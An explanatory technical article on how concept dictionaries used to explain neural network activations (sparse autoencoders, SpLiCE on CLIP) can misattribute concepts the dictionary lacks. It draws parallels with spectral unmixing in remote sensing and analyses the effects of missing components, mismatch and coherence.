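# What goes wrong when a concept dictionary lacks the concept a model uses

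## How a dictionary of concepts is used to explain an activation

Concept-based explanation methods describe what happens inside a neural network in terms people recognise, such as "wheel", "stripes" or "birthday party". A neural network computes its output in layers. For a given input, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, called the layer's activation. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) write a network as a function h that maps the input to the activation, followed by a function g that maps the activation to the prediction. People can't interpret the activation's numbers directly, so a common approach is to approximate the activation as a weighted sum of vectors that each stand for a concept, and to give the concepts with the largest weights as the explanation.

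A concept dictionary is a set of vectors that each represent a concept, and each vector is called an atom. An explanation that uses the dictionary can name only the concepts in it. If the network relied on a concept the dictionary lacks, the calculation still produces a list of concepts, and that list may look sensible.

Remote sensing researchers have faced the same difficulty for decades. A hyperspectral camera records light in hundreds of narrow wavelength bands, but one pixel often covers several materials. Analysts therefore break the pixel's spectrum down into the spectra of known materials, which is called spectral unmixing. They have a big advantage over people who study neural networks because they can sometimes visit the site and measure what was there.

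### The linear mixing model

Both calculations start from one equation:

y = Dx + e

Here y is the signal, a column of B numbers. These are either the brightness of a pixel in B bands or the entries of an activation. D is the dictionary, a B × m matrix whose columns are called atoms. The column x holds m weights, one per atom. Most should be zero, and the short list of atoms with non-zero weights is a sparse code. The term e is the part of y that the weighted atoms do not account for.

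An algorithm is given only y and D, and has to compute an estimate x̂ of the weights x. The residual, y − Dx̂, is the part of the signal that this estimate fails to reproduce. It can differ from e because the algorithm chooses the weights to make the residual small, so some of what belongs in e can end up in the weights.

In remote sensing, an atom is called an endmember, which is the spectrum of a pure material. A collection of endmembers is a spectral library, and a weight is an abundance. Bioucas-Dias, Plaza and colleagues (2012), in *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview*, interpret an abundance as the fraction of the pixel's area that the material covers. A pixel's abundances therefore cannot be negative and should add up to one. What counts as a pure material is partly a matter of choice. In their example of a brick path, the mortar needs its own endmember only if somebody cares how much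 mortar there is.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) laid out square patches of red metal and four other materials at its Oberpfaffenhofen site and flew an imaging spectrometer over them. In a simplified example with invented figures and only three bands, grass reflects 10% of green light, 5% of red and 50% of near-infrared, while the painted metal reflects 5%, 40% and 60%. A pixel that is 70% grass and 30% metal then reflects 8.5%, 15.5% and 53%. Unmixing recovers the weights 0.7 and 0.3 from these three measured values. Pixels in the real image are 0.7 m wide, so the metal in this pixel would cover about 0.15 square metres, an area that can be measured directly on the ground. In *Abundance Estimation Methods in Spectral Unmixing for Real Data*, Cerra, Pato and Carmona (2026) make a similar check by adding up the abundances over each patch, multiplying by the area of a pixel, and comparing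 the result with the patch's true area.

### Three ways of solving for the weights

Only one answer fits when there are two atoms and three noiseless bands, but many fit almost equally well when the library is long and the signal is noisy. The usual solvers differ in how they choose among them.

Non-negative least squares minimises the squared error ‖y − Dx‖² with every weight at or above zero. Fully constrained least squares adds the condition that the weights sum to one. The non-negative lasso drops that condition and adds a penalty on the weights, minimising ‖y − Dx‖² + λ(x₁ + … + xₘ), where a larger λ pushes more weights to exactly zero. The lasso is a substitute for the actual goal of finding the fewest atoms that fit the signal to within a given error. That problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method for it is known. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues point out that the lasso's penalty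 has no effect when the weights must sum to one, because it is then the same for every allowed set of weights.

The choice of constraint can change the answer a good deal. If the example pixel is in light shade and every band loses a fifth of its brightness, non-negative least squares gives 0.56 grass and 0.24 metal, which keeps the right proportions but sums to 0.8. Fully constrained least squares must sum to one, and its best fit is 0.85 grass and 0.15 metal, which is half the true share of metal. On DLR's evenly lit field, however, Cerra and colleagues found that the fully constrained method was usually the most accurate. Its worst errors were on small patches that share their pixels with other materials.

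### The same calculation on an image model

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared vector space. The signal y is the 512-number vector that CLIP computes for a photograph. The dictionary contains the vectors that CLIP's text encoder computes for the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of web image captions.

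Images and words occupied separate regions of the space, so the team subtracted the average image vector from each image vector and the average word vector from each word vector. They then ran a non-negative lasso with λ around 0.2 to 0.3, which leaves between 5 and 20 words per image. The list for one close-up photograph included "macro shot". They ruled out negative weights because few concepts have a usable opposite. "Day" has "night", but it is hard to say what minus "tiger" would be.

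There is no reason to make the weights sum to one, because a weight on "macro shot" is not a share of anything. Whether concepts add linearly is also an open question, which Bhalla and colleagues examined in a small test. They pasted two pictures into opposite corners of a blank canvas and checked whether the vector for the combined image was a mix of the two separate vectors. The best-fitting weights were between 0.42 and 0.48, close to a plain average. But the fitted mix had a cosine similarity of only about 0.76 with the real vector, which leaves about 40% of the real vector's squared length unexplained. The blank canvas and the shrunken pictures may account for part of that. For pairs of captions, the similarity was 0.88.

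### Fixed and learned dictionaries

The SpLiCE word list and a laboratory library of mineral spectra are both fixed in advance. A third kind of fixed dictionary comes from annotated examples. In TCAV, which Kůr and colleagues describe within their framework, the user supplies inputs with and without a concept and fits a linear boundary between their activations. The concept's vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary.

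In a learned dictionary, training produces the vectors and people name them afterwards. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns atoms and sparse codes together. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes an encoder that turns the activation into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder that multiplies that list by a matrix to rebuild the activation. It calls the columns of the matrix "candidate" feature directions and warns that a low training error alone does not make them interpretable. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels. The SAE has 32,000 atoms, of which 8 are active for each image patch. It reproduces over 88% of the variance in the activations, so even a dictionary of that size misses some of it.

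Remote sensing also learns dictionaries. *Optimal Transport Based Hyperspectral Unmixing for Highly Mixed Observations* (2025) uses an autoencoder whose encoder outputs abundances and whose decoder weights are the endmembers. It also seems natural for work on activations to borrow from remote sensing. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires every atom to be a weighted average of real activations, much like picking endmembers from the image's own pixels. Learning a dictionary is appealing for much the same reason in both fields. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues note that laboratory spectra are rarely measured under the same conditions as the image, and that learning the library from the image avoids a delicate calibration between the two.

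### Four faults that look alike

A selection is spurious when the decomposition gives weight to an atom whose material or concept is not in the signal. Several faults can cause this.

The dictionary may lack an atom for something that contributes to the signal, called a missing component. If the library for the example pixel held grass and bitumen but no metal, the fit would assign the metal's light to those two and bias their weights.

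A dictionary can also contain an atom that no longer matches the component it stands for. Rasti, Zouaoui and colleagues (2023), in *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing*, list the usual reasons: moisture changes the spectrum of soil, the seasons change the spectrum of a leaf, and slopes and shadows change the light. The gap between the true component and its atom is called library mismatch. A dictionary built from a word list is prone to it too, because one vector for "dog" has to represent every dog.

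Irrelevant atoms do the most harm when they resemble relevant ones. The standard measure of this resemblance is coherence, the largest cosine similarity between two different atoms. Grass and metal in the three-band example have a cosine similarity of 0.88. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues used 342 spectra from a US Geological Survey library in 224 bands, after discarding any within about 3 degrees of another, which still permits a coherence of nearly 0.999. In simulated mixtures with moderate noise, a well-tuned lasso still picked the right materials as long as a pixel held no more than about eight, though every true material was in the library in that test.

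The last fault is a wrong sparsity level. Using a library of 18 spectra, Cerra and colleagues varied the limit on how many could appear in each pixel. With only one allowed, the average error in patch area was 51%, and the smallest patches disappeared because their pixels were assigned to grass. The error was 16% with six allowed and 20% with no limit, so on this image allowing too few materials did far more damage than allowing too many. A strong sparsity penalty can also remove the main component. In the invented pixel, a λ above about 0.22 deletes the grass, although grass covers 70% of the ground, because the brighter metal spectrum can account for most of the light with less total weight.

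A larger dictionary is more likely to contain the right concept, but it also contains more concepts that could be mistaken for it.

### How far the comparison with spectra holds

| | Spectra | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ground truth | Sometimes available, as with DLR's measured patches | No independent measurement of which concepts a trained model combined |
| Dimensions | 224 bands in the Geological Survey test | 512 in CLIP, 768 in DINOv2 |
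| Number of atoms | 6 or 18 in the tests on DLR's field, 342 in the Geological Survey test | 15,000 words for CLIP, 32,000 learned atoms for DINOv2 |
| Similarity of atoms | As little as 3 degrees apart | Word pairs above cosine 0.9 removed (about 26 degrees); learned atoms mostly dissimilar, with tight clusters |
| Meaning of a weight | Share of the pixel's area | A strength with no physical unit |
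| Linear mixing | Follows from physics in some scenes | A hypothesis, at best approximate |

Ground truth is scarce even in remote sensing. DLR's field is one source, and *A benchmark linear unmixing dataset with spectral variability and ground truth* describes another, a laboratory set of checkerboard mixtures of four endmembers in known proportions.

The difference in the last row matters most for the mathematics. Light adds up linearly when each ray meets only one material before reaching the camera, as it does over a flat patchwork of surfaces, but not when it bounces between trees and soil or when grains of different minerals are mixed. An analyst can often tell from the scene which case applies.

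The corresponding assumption for activations is the linear representation hypothesis. Fel and colleagues define it as the claim that an activation is a sparse sum of directions from a large dictionary whose atoms are nearly at right angles to one another. Their measurements on DINOv2 only partly fit this. A non-negligible share of the atoms form tight clusters, and after training, the dictionary as a whole was more coherent than the random vectors it started from. Three atoms, which encode position in the image, are active across the entire dataset. The team notes that some of the clustering may reflect how SAEs allocate their atoms rather than how the network is organised. They propose an alternative in which an activation is a sum of several mixtures, each with the same form as the remote-sensing model, where the weights are non-negative and add up to one.

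### Encoding a concept and using it

Bhalla and colleagues found "lilac flowers" among the concepts for photographs of monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the validation photographs show purple flowers. So CLIP encodes the flowers, meaning that a suitable method can recover information about them from the activation. This doesn't show whether a classifier needs the flowers to recognise the butterfly.

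A model uses a concept if its output depends on the part of the activation that carries the concept. One can test this by subtracting the atom's contribution from y, feeding the altered activation to g, and checking whether the prediction changes. The decomposition y = Dx + e does not involve g, so the weights in x alone can show that the activation encodes a concept, but not that the model uses it.

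*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how well the model still predicted words. How easily a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could detect a property did not correlate with how much word prediction depended on it.

A concept can be easy to read from activations that don't affect the model's answer and hard to read from activations that do. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained an image model to count shapes, then copied parts of the activations from one image's run into another's. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those patches' activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate,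 but a swap could change the model's count from one to two.

The SAE features that a probe relies on can also differ from those that affect the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features in both groups flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the shared features flipped 12% and the probe-only features 9%, so some of the probe-only features probably do affect the answer.

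Interventions also have limits. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that later parts of a network can partly compensate for a removed component, so a small effect does not prove that the model ignored that component. It also matters which model receives the altered activation. When Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for glasses to zero, a classifier's accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender barely moved, but the classifier was using the vector rebuilt from words rather than CLIP's original one.

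Completeness measures the effect of that substitution by how well the model's outputs can be reproduced from the dictionary's account of its activations. Kůr and colleagues prove that if a change in the activation can move the output by at most L times the size of the change, the error in the output is at most L times the reconstruction error. This bound applies to the vectors, not their labels, so concept scores can satisfy it while carrying information beyond the concepts they are named for, which researchers call leakage.

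## Mathematical analysis: what a sparse code returns when the true component is absent

Suppose a signal contains some atoms from the dictionary and one component that the dictionary lacks:

y = Dx + am

Here *m* is the unit vector in the direction of the missing component, and *a* is the component's strength. Leaving out noise isolates the missing component's effect. The algorithm has to build the vector *am* out of the wrong atoms or leave it in the residual. It usually does some of each, and simple geometry determines how much of each.

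### Where least squares puts the missing component

Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that make the residual perpendicular to every atom, because any remaining overlap with an atom would be a chance to reduce the error further. In symbols, Dᵀ(y − Dx̂) = 0. If no atom is a combination of the others, this equation has one solution:

x̂ = (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀy = x + a(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀm

The estimate is the true weights x plus a bias, which is a times the weights with which the atoms best approximate m. That approximation is Pm, the projection of m onto the atoms' span (the set of all their weighted sums). Only a(m − Pm), the part of the missing component outside that span, appears in the residual. Of the missing component's energy, or squared length, a²‖Pm‖² is wrongly attributed to the atoms and a²(1 − ‖Pm‖²) stays in the residual.

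In an invented three-dimensional example, the dictionary has two atoms, "wheel" (1, 0, 0) and "stripes" (0, 1, 0), and lacks the concept m = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53). The signal contains one unit of wheel, no stripes, and half a unit of m, which adds up to (1.3, 0.3, 0.265). Least squares returns 1.3 for "wheel" and 0.3 for "stripes", so it overstates the wheel by 30% and gives a positive weight to stripes, which are absent. The fit still accounts for 1.78 of the signal's 1.85 units of energy, or about 96%. The missing concept is half as strong as the wheel, but the two atoms absorb 72% of its energy.

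A signal that actually contained 1.3 of "wheel" and 0.3 of "stripes", plus some noise in the third entry, would consist of the same three numbers. Telling the two cases apart requires information beyond this signal and this dictionary, such as the usual size of the noise or the residuals of many other signals.

The usual test of whether a model uses a concept, removing its atom and measuring the change in output, can also mislead here. Suppose the network's output is the dot product of the activation with m. Subtracting the 0.3 of "stripes" lowers that output from 1.10 to 0.92, a drop of 16%. An experimenter could conclude that the network uses stripes, although the output changed only because the "stripes" direction overlaps with the missing concept.

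### What constraints and penalties change

The solvers described earlier treat the same signal differently.

| Method | "Wheel" (true value 1) | "Stripes" (true value 0) | Energy explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.3 | 0.3 | 96% |
| Non-negative least squares | 1.3 | 0.3 | 96% |
| Lasso, λ = 0.3 | 1.15 | 0.15 | 94% |
| Lasso, λ = 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 86% |
| Fully constrained least squares | 1.0 | 0 | 86% |

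Requiring non-negative weights makes no difference here because both weights were already positive. The constraint helps when the missing component points away from an atom. If the second entry of m were −0.6, ordinary least squares would give "stripes" a weight of −0.3, while the non-negative version would give it zero and explain only 91% of the energy. The explanation would then have one fewer false entry, and its larger residual would make the missing component easier to notice. Reflectance spectra have no negative entries, so a missing material can never point away from a library spectrum.

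Bioucas-Dias and colleagues report a theorem that, for libraries of this kind, if a sufficiently sparse non-negative set of weights reproduces the signal exactly, no other non-negative set does. This uniqueness doesn't guarantee that the weights identify the right materials. If the missing material's spectrum equals a mixture of two library spectra, the fit can be exact and unique but attribute the signal to those two materials instead of the missing one.

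The sum-to-one condition gives the correct answer in the table only because the known atoms' true weights happen to add up to one and m overlaps equally with both atoms. In a real pixel, the missing material takes up some of the area. If the wheel atom stands for a material covering two-thirds of a pixel and m for one covering the other third, the fully constrained fit gives 0.83 and 0.17, because it splits the missing third equally between the two atoms. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues write that researchers may expect the fractions to sum to less than one when an algorithm can't account for every material, and that it is unclear whether relaxing the condition is better than treating the shortfall as modelling error.

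For perpendicular atoms of length one, the lasso computes each weight by subtracting λ/2 from the atom's dot product with the signal, and sets the weight to zero if the result is negative. Raising λ to 0.6 therefore removes the false weight of 0.3 on "stripes". It would also remove a correct weight of 0.3 on "stripes" in another image, because the penalty filters weights by size.

### Which atom the lasso picks first

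When λ is very large, every weight is zero. Giving atom dⱼ a small weight t changes the lasso's objective by about t(λ − 2dⱼ·y), where y is the signal, so it lowers the objective only if 2dⱼ·y is greater than λ. As λ falls, the first atom to get a nonzero weight is therefore the one with the largest dot product with y. If all atoms have length one, this is also the atom with the highest cosine similarity to y.

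Unless all dictionary entries are scaled to the same length, an entry's length affects whether the sparse code keeps it. This is why a strong penalty removed grass from the earlier pixel and kept metal. Grass has the higher cosine similarity with the pixel (0.98 against 0.95), but metal has the larger dot product (0.38 against 0.28) because its vector is longer.

With a missing component, the dot product of an atom with the signal becomes

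dⱼ·y = dⱼ·(Dx) + a(dⱼ·m)

The last term can make an absent concept score higher than a present one. Suppose a concept in the dictionary is present at strength 0.3, the concept missing from the dictionary is present at 0.5, and the atom for an absent concept has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the missing concept. If there are no other overlaps, the absent concept scores 0.4 and the present one 0.3. A short list of the highest-scoring concepts may then include the absent concept and omit the present one.

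Orthogonal matching pursuit is a greedy alternative to the lasso. *Hyperspectral Unmixing by Nuclear Norm Difference Maximization based Dictionary Pruning* (2018) describes the method as finding the atom most similar to the residual, storing it, updating the residual and repeating. Its first choice is the same as the lasso's when the atoms have length one. Once it has found the atoms that are present, the residual is mostly the missing component, so any further picks go to atoms that resemble that component. If an analyst allows ten entries when only six are needed, up to four can go to such atoms.

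A sparse autoencoder's encoder multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, adds an offset to each result, and sets the negative or smaller ones to zero, rather than solving a new optimisation problem for each signal. If wⱼ is the row of that matrix for atom j, a missing component adds a(wⱼ·m) to the atom's score, which can activate an atom that was just below the cut-off. The encoder's rows need not match the decoder's atoms, so the least-squares formula gives only a rough guide to the size of the error.

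### Why a larger dictionary explains more without naming better

Adding an atom to the dictionary can never increase the smallest achievable squared error, whatever the atom represents, because the solver can give it a weight of zero. This also holds when the number of active atoms is limited. If the limit is six, for example, the best six atoms from the enlarged dictionary fit at least as well as the best six from the original.

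Suppose someone adds the atom (0, 0.8, 0.6), labelled "ladder", to the three-dimensional example. The signal contains no ladder, but the atom has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the missing concept, m. Non-negative least squares now returns 1.3 for "wheel", zero for "stripes" and 0.40 for "ladder", and the energy explained rises from 96% to 99.9%. The list still has one false entry, now "ladder", and the wheel is still 30% too strong. Adding m instead would have given the correct weights and explained 100% of the energy. With even 1% noise in the data, the 99.9% and 100% fits would look equally good.

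The energy explained is informative only together with the number of active atoms. If there is no sparsity limit and negative weights are allowed, a dictionary of 10,000 atoms in 768 dimensions can reproduce almost any activation exactly, including random noise.

Ideally, a new atom would take over the weight wrongly assigned to other atoms, as m would in the example. A reader can't tell from the residual alone whether that has happened.

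### Coherent and incoherent dictionaries

How much of a missing component ends up in the residual depends on how closely the available atoms resemble it. In the simplest case, a fit with a single atom, the atom's weight is a times its cosine similarity with m.

| Closest available atom | Weight given to it | Missing energy left in the residual |
|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees away, like close pairs in a mineral library | 0.999a | 0.3% |
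| 7 degrees away | 0.993a | 1.5% |
| 26 degrees away, the limit for pairs in the CLIP word list | 0.90a | 19% |
| 82 degrees away, the best of 10,000 random directions in 768 dimensions | 0.14a | 98% |

The last row follows from the cosine similarity between m and a random direction in 768 dimensions, which is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036. The largest of 10,000 such draws is typically a little under four standard deviations from zero, at about 0.14. The ten best matches together capture only around 15% of the missing energy. An incoherent dictionary with a tight sparsity limit therefore tends to leave a missing concept unexplained, while a coherent one tends to mislabel it and leave a small residual.

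Learned and word-based dictionaries lie between these extremes. Their atoms are not random, and a long word list that lacks a concept probably includes related words. A near match can also be good enough. Few readers would mind if an explanation used "dog" because "puppy" was missing from the dictionary. But two similar mineral spectra may belong to materials that a geologist wants to distinguish.

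Mineral libraries are among the more difficult dictionaries for sparse methods. The US Geological Survey's library covers more than 1,300 materials, and *Semiblind Hyperspectral Unmixing in the Presence of Spectral Library Mismatches* (2015) lists its very high coherence, its size and the mismatch between library and scene as separate obstacles. *A Dual Symmetric Gauss-Seidel Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers* (2019) used 240 randomly chosen spectra from the library, and their coherence was still very close to one.

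Coherent atoms can also magnify an error. Two atoms of length one that are 3 degrees apart differ by a vector of length only 0.052. To reproduce a disturbance of length 0.02 along that difference, least squares has to raise one weight by 0.38 and lower the other by 0.38. A missing component of strength 0.4 can cause this without resembling either atom, because it needs a cosine similarity of only 0.05 with the direction of the difference. Most of the missing component then stays in the residual, which gives some warning. Requiring non-negative weights limits the error, because weight stops shifting between the atoms when one of the weights reaches zero.

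A standard theorem guarantees that, without noise, orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit (the lasso's noiseless counterpart) find the right atoms if there are fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) of them, where μ is the coherence. The guarantee weakens as coherence rises, and at μ = 0.999 it covers only signals with one atom. This is a worst-case result, and real performance is much better. Bioucas-Dias and colleagues compared a group of spectra at least 7 degrees apart with a group containing pairs less than 4 degrees apart. Without noise, they recovered the abundances almost perfectly in the first group, and also in the closer group for mixtures of up to 20 materials. When noise made up about 0.3% of the signal's energy, results for the closer group were still useful for up to five materials, with a squared error in the abundances of at most about a tenth of their squared size.

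If one of the true materials had been missing from the library and its nearest neighbour were 3 degrees away, the extra energy in the residual would have been smaller than the noise. So high coherence, a moderate problem with a complete library, becomes much worse when the library is incomplete.

Rasti and colleagues conclude that analysts need to prune a library to reduce its coherence, either before or during the regression. But pruning can also create missing components. If an analyst drops one of two spectra that are 3 degrees apart and the scene contains the dropped one, the fit will assign almost full strength to the other and leave almost no residual. This is harmless if the two entries are duplicates of one material.

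### When a component is slightly off its atom

Library mismatch, where the dictionary's atom is close to the true component but not identical to it, is a milder version of the same problem. If the true component is at an angle θ to its atom d, it equals cos θ · d + sin θ · v, where v is a unit vector perpendicular to d. The second term behaves like a missing component of strength sin θ. At 10 degrees, d still gets a weight of 0.98, and 3% of the component's energy is left for other atoms to fit.

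A small angle between the true component and its dictionary entry usually does little harm in an incoherent dictionary, but it matters in a coherent one. Suppose two minerals are 3 degrees apart in the library, and the grain size of a sample has shifted its spectrum 2 degrees towards the wrong one. The spectrum is then 1 degree from the wrong entry and 2 degrees from the right one, so any method that starts by choosing the best match will choose the wrong mineral first.

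Signal-processing researchers have studied mismatch most thoroughly for sums of pure tones. The usual dictionary for n samples contains n evenly spaced frequencies. Its atoms are exactly perpendicular, so the coherence is zero, but a real tone can have any frequency, and one that falls between the grid frequencies still spreads over many atoms. A tone that is off by a tenth of the spacing gives its nearest atom a weight of 0.98, the two neighbours 0.11 and 0.09, and the others smaller weights, in inverse proportion to their distance from the tone. A tone halfway between two grid frequencies gives 0.64 to each, and capturing 95% of its energy takes 8 atoms, while capturing 99% takes about 40.

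*Sensitivity to Basis Mismatch in Compressed Sensing* (Chi, Scharf and colleagues, 2011) analyses what happens when the assumed atoms differ from the true ones in compressed sensing, which recovers sparse signals from fewer measurements than classical methods need. The theory assumes that a few atoms can represent the signal well. The paper bounds the error of the best approximation with k atoms under this mismatch, and also the error of basis pursuit. Both sets of bounds grow linearly with the mismatch and with the number of grid points. Making the grid finer may therefore not tighten the bounds, because it reduces the mismatch but increases the number of points.

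A finer grid also makes neighbouring atoms more alike. *Sparse Spikes Deconvolution on Thin Grids* (2015) examines the lasso on a related task, finding the positions of sharp spikes in a blurred recording. On a very fine grid, the lasso returns the spikes in pairs, and this can happen even when the true positions are on the grid. Arbitrarily small noise is enough to stop it from returning the correct set of positions. Returning a neighbouring position is a tolerable mistake when the atoms are points on a line, but a concept dictionary has no such ordering, so a false second entry may have a very different label.

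### How large the error from mismatch can be

Herman and Strohmer (2009), in *General Deviants*, give a more reassuring result. In their model the signal comes from a dictionary A but the solver has A + E, where E is the error in the atoms. The mismatch then acts as an extra noise term Ex, which depends on the signal and gets larger as the weights do. For a signal made of K atoms, with additive noise as well, they prove that the error in the recovered weights is at most

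C(κε_A + ε_b)‖b‖

where ‖b‖ is the length of the noiseless signal, ε_A is the relative error in the dictionary, ε_b is the relative size of the noise, and κ and C depend on the dictionary. The error therefore grows in proportion to the mismatch rather than jumping suddenly. In one of their examples, a mismatch of 5% raises C from 5.5 to 9.1.

The errors in their simulations were far below the bound. They generated random dictionaries of 512 atoms in 128 dimensions and signals with 10 active atoms, then perturbed the dictionary by 1%, 5% or 10%. Over 100 trials, the average error in the weights was 0.97%, 4.9% and 9.7%, respectively. They also proved that even knowing the active atoms in advance would leave a worst-case error of the same order.

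Herman and Strohmer reach a less pessimistic result than Chi and colleagues partly because they assume that every small group of atoms is nearly perpendicular. They measure departures from this with a constant that must stay below about 0.41 for groups of 2K atoms, or lower if there is mismatch. For two atoms of length one, the constant equals their cosine similarity. A mineral library containing a pair with a similarity of 0.999 therefore fails the condition even for signals with a single material, as would a word list with one pair at 0.9.

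The theorem covers a missing component, which can be treated as additive noise of size a. With no other mismatch and C = 5.5, a missing component of strength 0.1 could cause a total error of up to 0.55 in the weights. However, the guarantee holds only if the user sets the solver's residual limit to at least a. Someone who doesn't suspect a missing component will probably set the limit too low, and the solver then has to adjust the weights on the available components to account for the missing one.

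Herman and Strohmer also suggest using basis pursuit only to choose the atoms and then estimating their weights with least squares. This is sensible when the dictionary is complete, since it undoes the penalty's shrinkage. But in the three-dimensional example, the lasso with λ = 0.6 gave "wheel" its correct weight of 1.0, and refitting with that atom alone brings the weight back to an incorrect 1.3.

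### Dictionaries with continuous atoms

If mismatch comes from forcing a continuous quantity onto a grid, one remedy is to remove the grid. *Compressed Sensing Off the Grid* (Tang, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2012) uses a dictionary that contains a tone for every possible frequency. Its method looks for the combination of tones that matches the observed samples with the smallest total weight. The dictionary is infinite, but for pure tones the search becomes a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. The solution also yields a curve over the frequencies whose height reaches one at the frequencies present and stays below one elsewhere.

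Tang and colleagues prove that the method recovers a noiseless sum of s tones exactly, with high probability, from a number of randomly chosen samples that grows roughly as s log s log n. The theorem assumes random phases and tones at least about 4/n apart, although a separation of about 1/n seemed to be enough in their simulations. They write that the result "completely obviates the basis mismatch conundrum". Because a continuous dictionary contains arbitrarily similar atoms, the dictionary's coherence matters less in their setting than how close together the atoms in the true signal are.

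Other methods keep a finite list of atoms but allow each one to move. Tan, Yang and Nehorai (2013), in *Joint Sparse Recovery Method for Compressed Sensing with Structured Dictionary Mismatches*, write each true atom as aᵢ + βᵢbᵢ, where aᵢ is the atom on the grid, bᵢ is the known direction in which it changes, and βᵢ is the unknown size of that change. Their penalty selects aᵢ and bᵢ as a pair, so a correction can't appear without its atom. When they use the method to find the direction of radar targets, a target midway between two grid points can still appear as two targets. They merge the two, assuming that real targets are at least one grid step apart.

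In *Super-Resolution Compressed Sensing*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2014) gradually adjust the frequencies and weights together. From 20 samples of a 64-point signal, their method could usually separate two tones only a tenth of 1/64 apart, much closer than the theorem of Tang and colleagues allows. However, the method is not guaranteed to find the right answer. Fang and colleagues also note that it is unclear how to extend the semidefinite program beyond tones.

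All of these methods require a description of how an atom can vary. A formula describes this for a tone, and the geometry supplies one for a radar target. A list of word vectors does not show how the vector for "dog" should change with breed, pose and lighting. One could try to estimate such directions of change from examples, but each added direction also enlarges the span of the dictionary, which gives the code more ways to represent a missing concept with the wrong atoms.

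A continuous dictionary also doesn't help with a component outside its family. A click in an audio recording is a spike in a single sample, and it overlaps equally and weakly with every frequency. Tang and colleagues' program has to match every observed sample exactly, so if the click falls on one of them, the program has to represent it with tones that aren't in the recording.

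## Controlled tests with spectra: removing the right entry and adding irrelevant ones

The algebra gives the error for one signal and one library. It doesn't show how large the error is for materials that people need to tell apart, so researchers have built signals of known composition and then changed the library. Koeppen and Hamilton (2005), in *Discrimination of glass and phyllosilicate minerals in thermal infrared data*, withheld the correct entries. Koeppen (2008) reprints the study in full in *Understanding the Composition and Evolution of the Martian Surface*.

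The tests were designed to measure how reliably an analyst can separate glass from phyllosilicates, the layered minerals found in clay. Water breaks glass down fairly quickly, so glass often indicates volcanic rock that has had little contact with water, while clay minerals form when rock weathers. The two look alike in the thermal infrared, where a surface gives off its own radiation, because their emission dips in the same two broad regions of the spectrum.

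### Mixtures with a known answer

The library held two glasses and seven clay minerals. One glass is almost pure silica. The other, silica-K₂O glass, is 78% silica with some aluminium, potassium and sodium oxides, and its spectrum resembles those of natural obsidian and pumice. Koeppen and Hamilton paired each glass with each clay and added the two spectra on a computer in nine proportions, from 90:10 to 10:90, making 126 mixtures. Another 56 mixtures also contained a feldspar and a pyroxene, to resemble volcanic rock.

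Their solver fits all the spectra by least squares, discards any with negative weights, and repeats until no negative weights remain. Every library also included a flat spectrum so that the solver could adjust the depth of all the dips together. The fit error is the root-mean-square difference between the mixture and the fit, measured in emissivity, which runs from 0 to 1.

With the full library, the solver returned every composition with zero error. This was guaranteed because the mixtures were sums of the same spectra, so any error in the later runs came from the missing entries alone. The mixtures were less realistic than physical samples because they had no added noise or grain-size effects, such as fine clay particles clinging to larger grains, and were calculated assuming linear mixing. Koeppen and Hamilton cite an earlier experiment in which the same method recovered mineral abundances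 in physical mixtures to within 4% on average. Feely and Christensen, in *Quantitative compositional analysis using thermal emission spectroscopy*, tested the method on real igneous and metamorphic rocks, using a library of 36 minerals.

### Withholding one spectrum at a time

In the simplest test, each of the nine spectra served as the signal in turn, and the solver had to fit it with the other eight.

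| Withheld spectrum | Weight on glasses | Weight on clays | Fit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silica-K₂O glass | 24% | 76% | 0.023 |
| Pure silica glass | 100% | 0% | 0.052 |
| Illite | 11% | 89% | 0.006 |
| Saponite | 7% | 93% | 0.008 |
| Ca-montmorillonite | 6% | 94% | 0.023 |
| Kaolinite | 1.5% | 98.5% | 0.009 |
| Nontronite | 0% | 100% | 0.010 |
| Fe-smectite | 0% | 100% | 0.005 |
| Halloysite | 0% | 100% | 0.005 |

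The exact mineral is wrong in all nine cases because the right one is never available, but in eight the answer is still mostly correct about whether the sample is glass or clay. The exception is silica-K₂O glass, which the solver rebuilt mainly from the clays saponite and kaolinite, with the other glass contributing 24%.

The fit error doesn't show which sample the solver got badly wrong. It is largest for pure silica glass, which the solver put entirely in the right class. Silica-K₂O glass and Ca-montmorillonite have the same error, although the solver put 76% of one and only 6% of the other in the wrong class.

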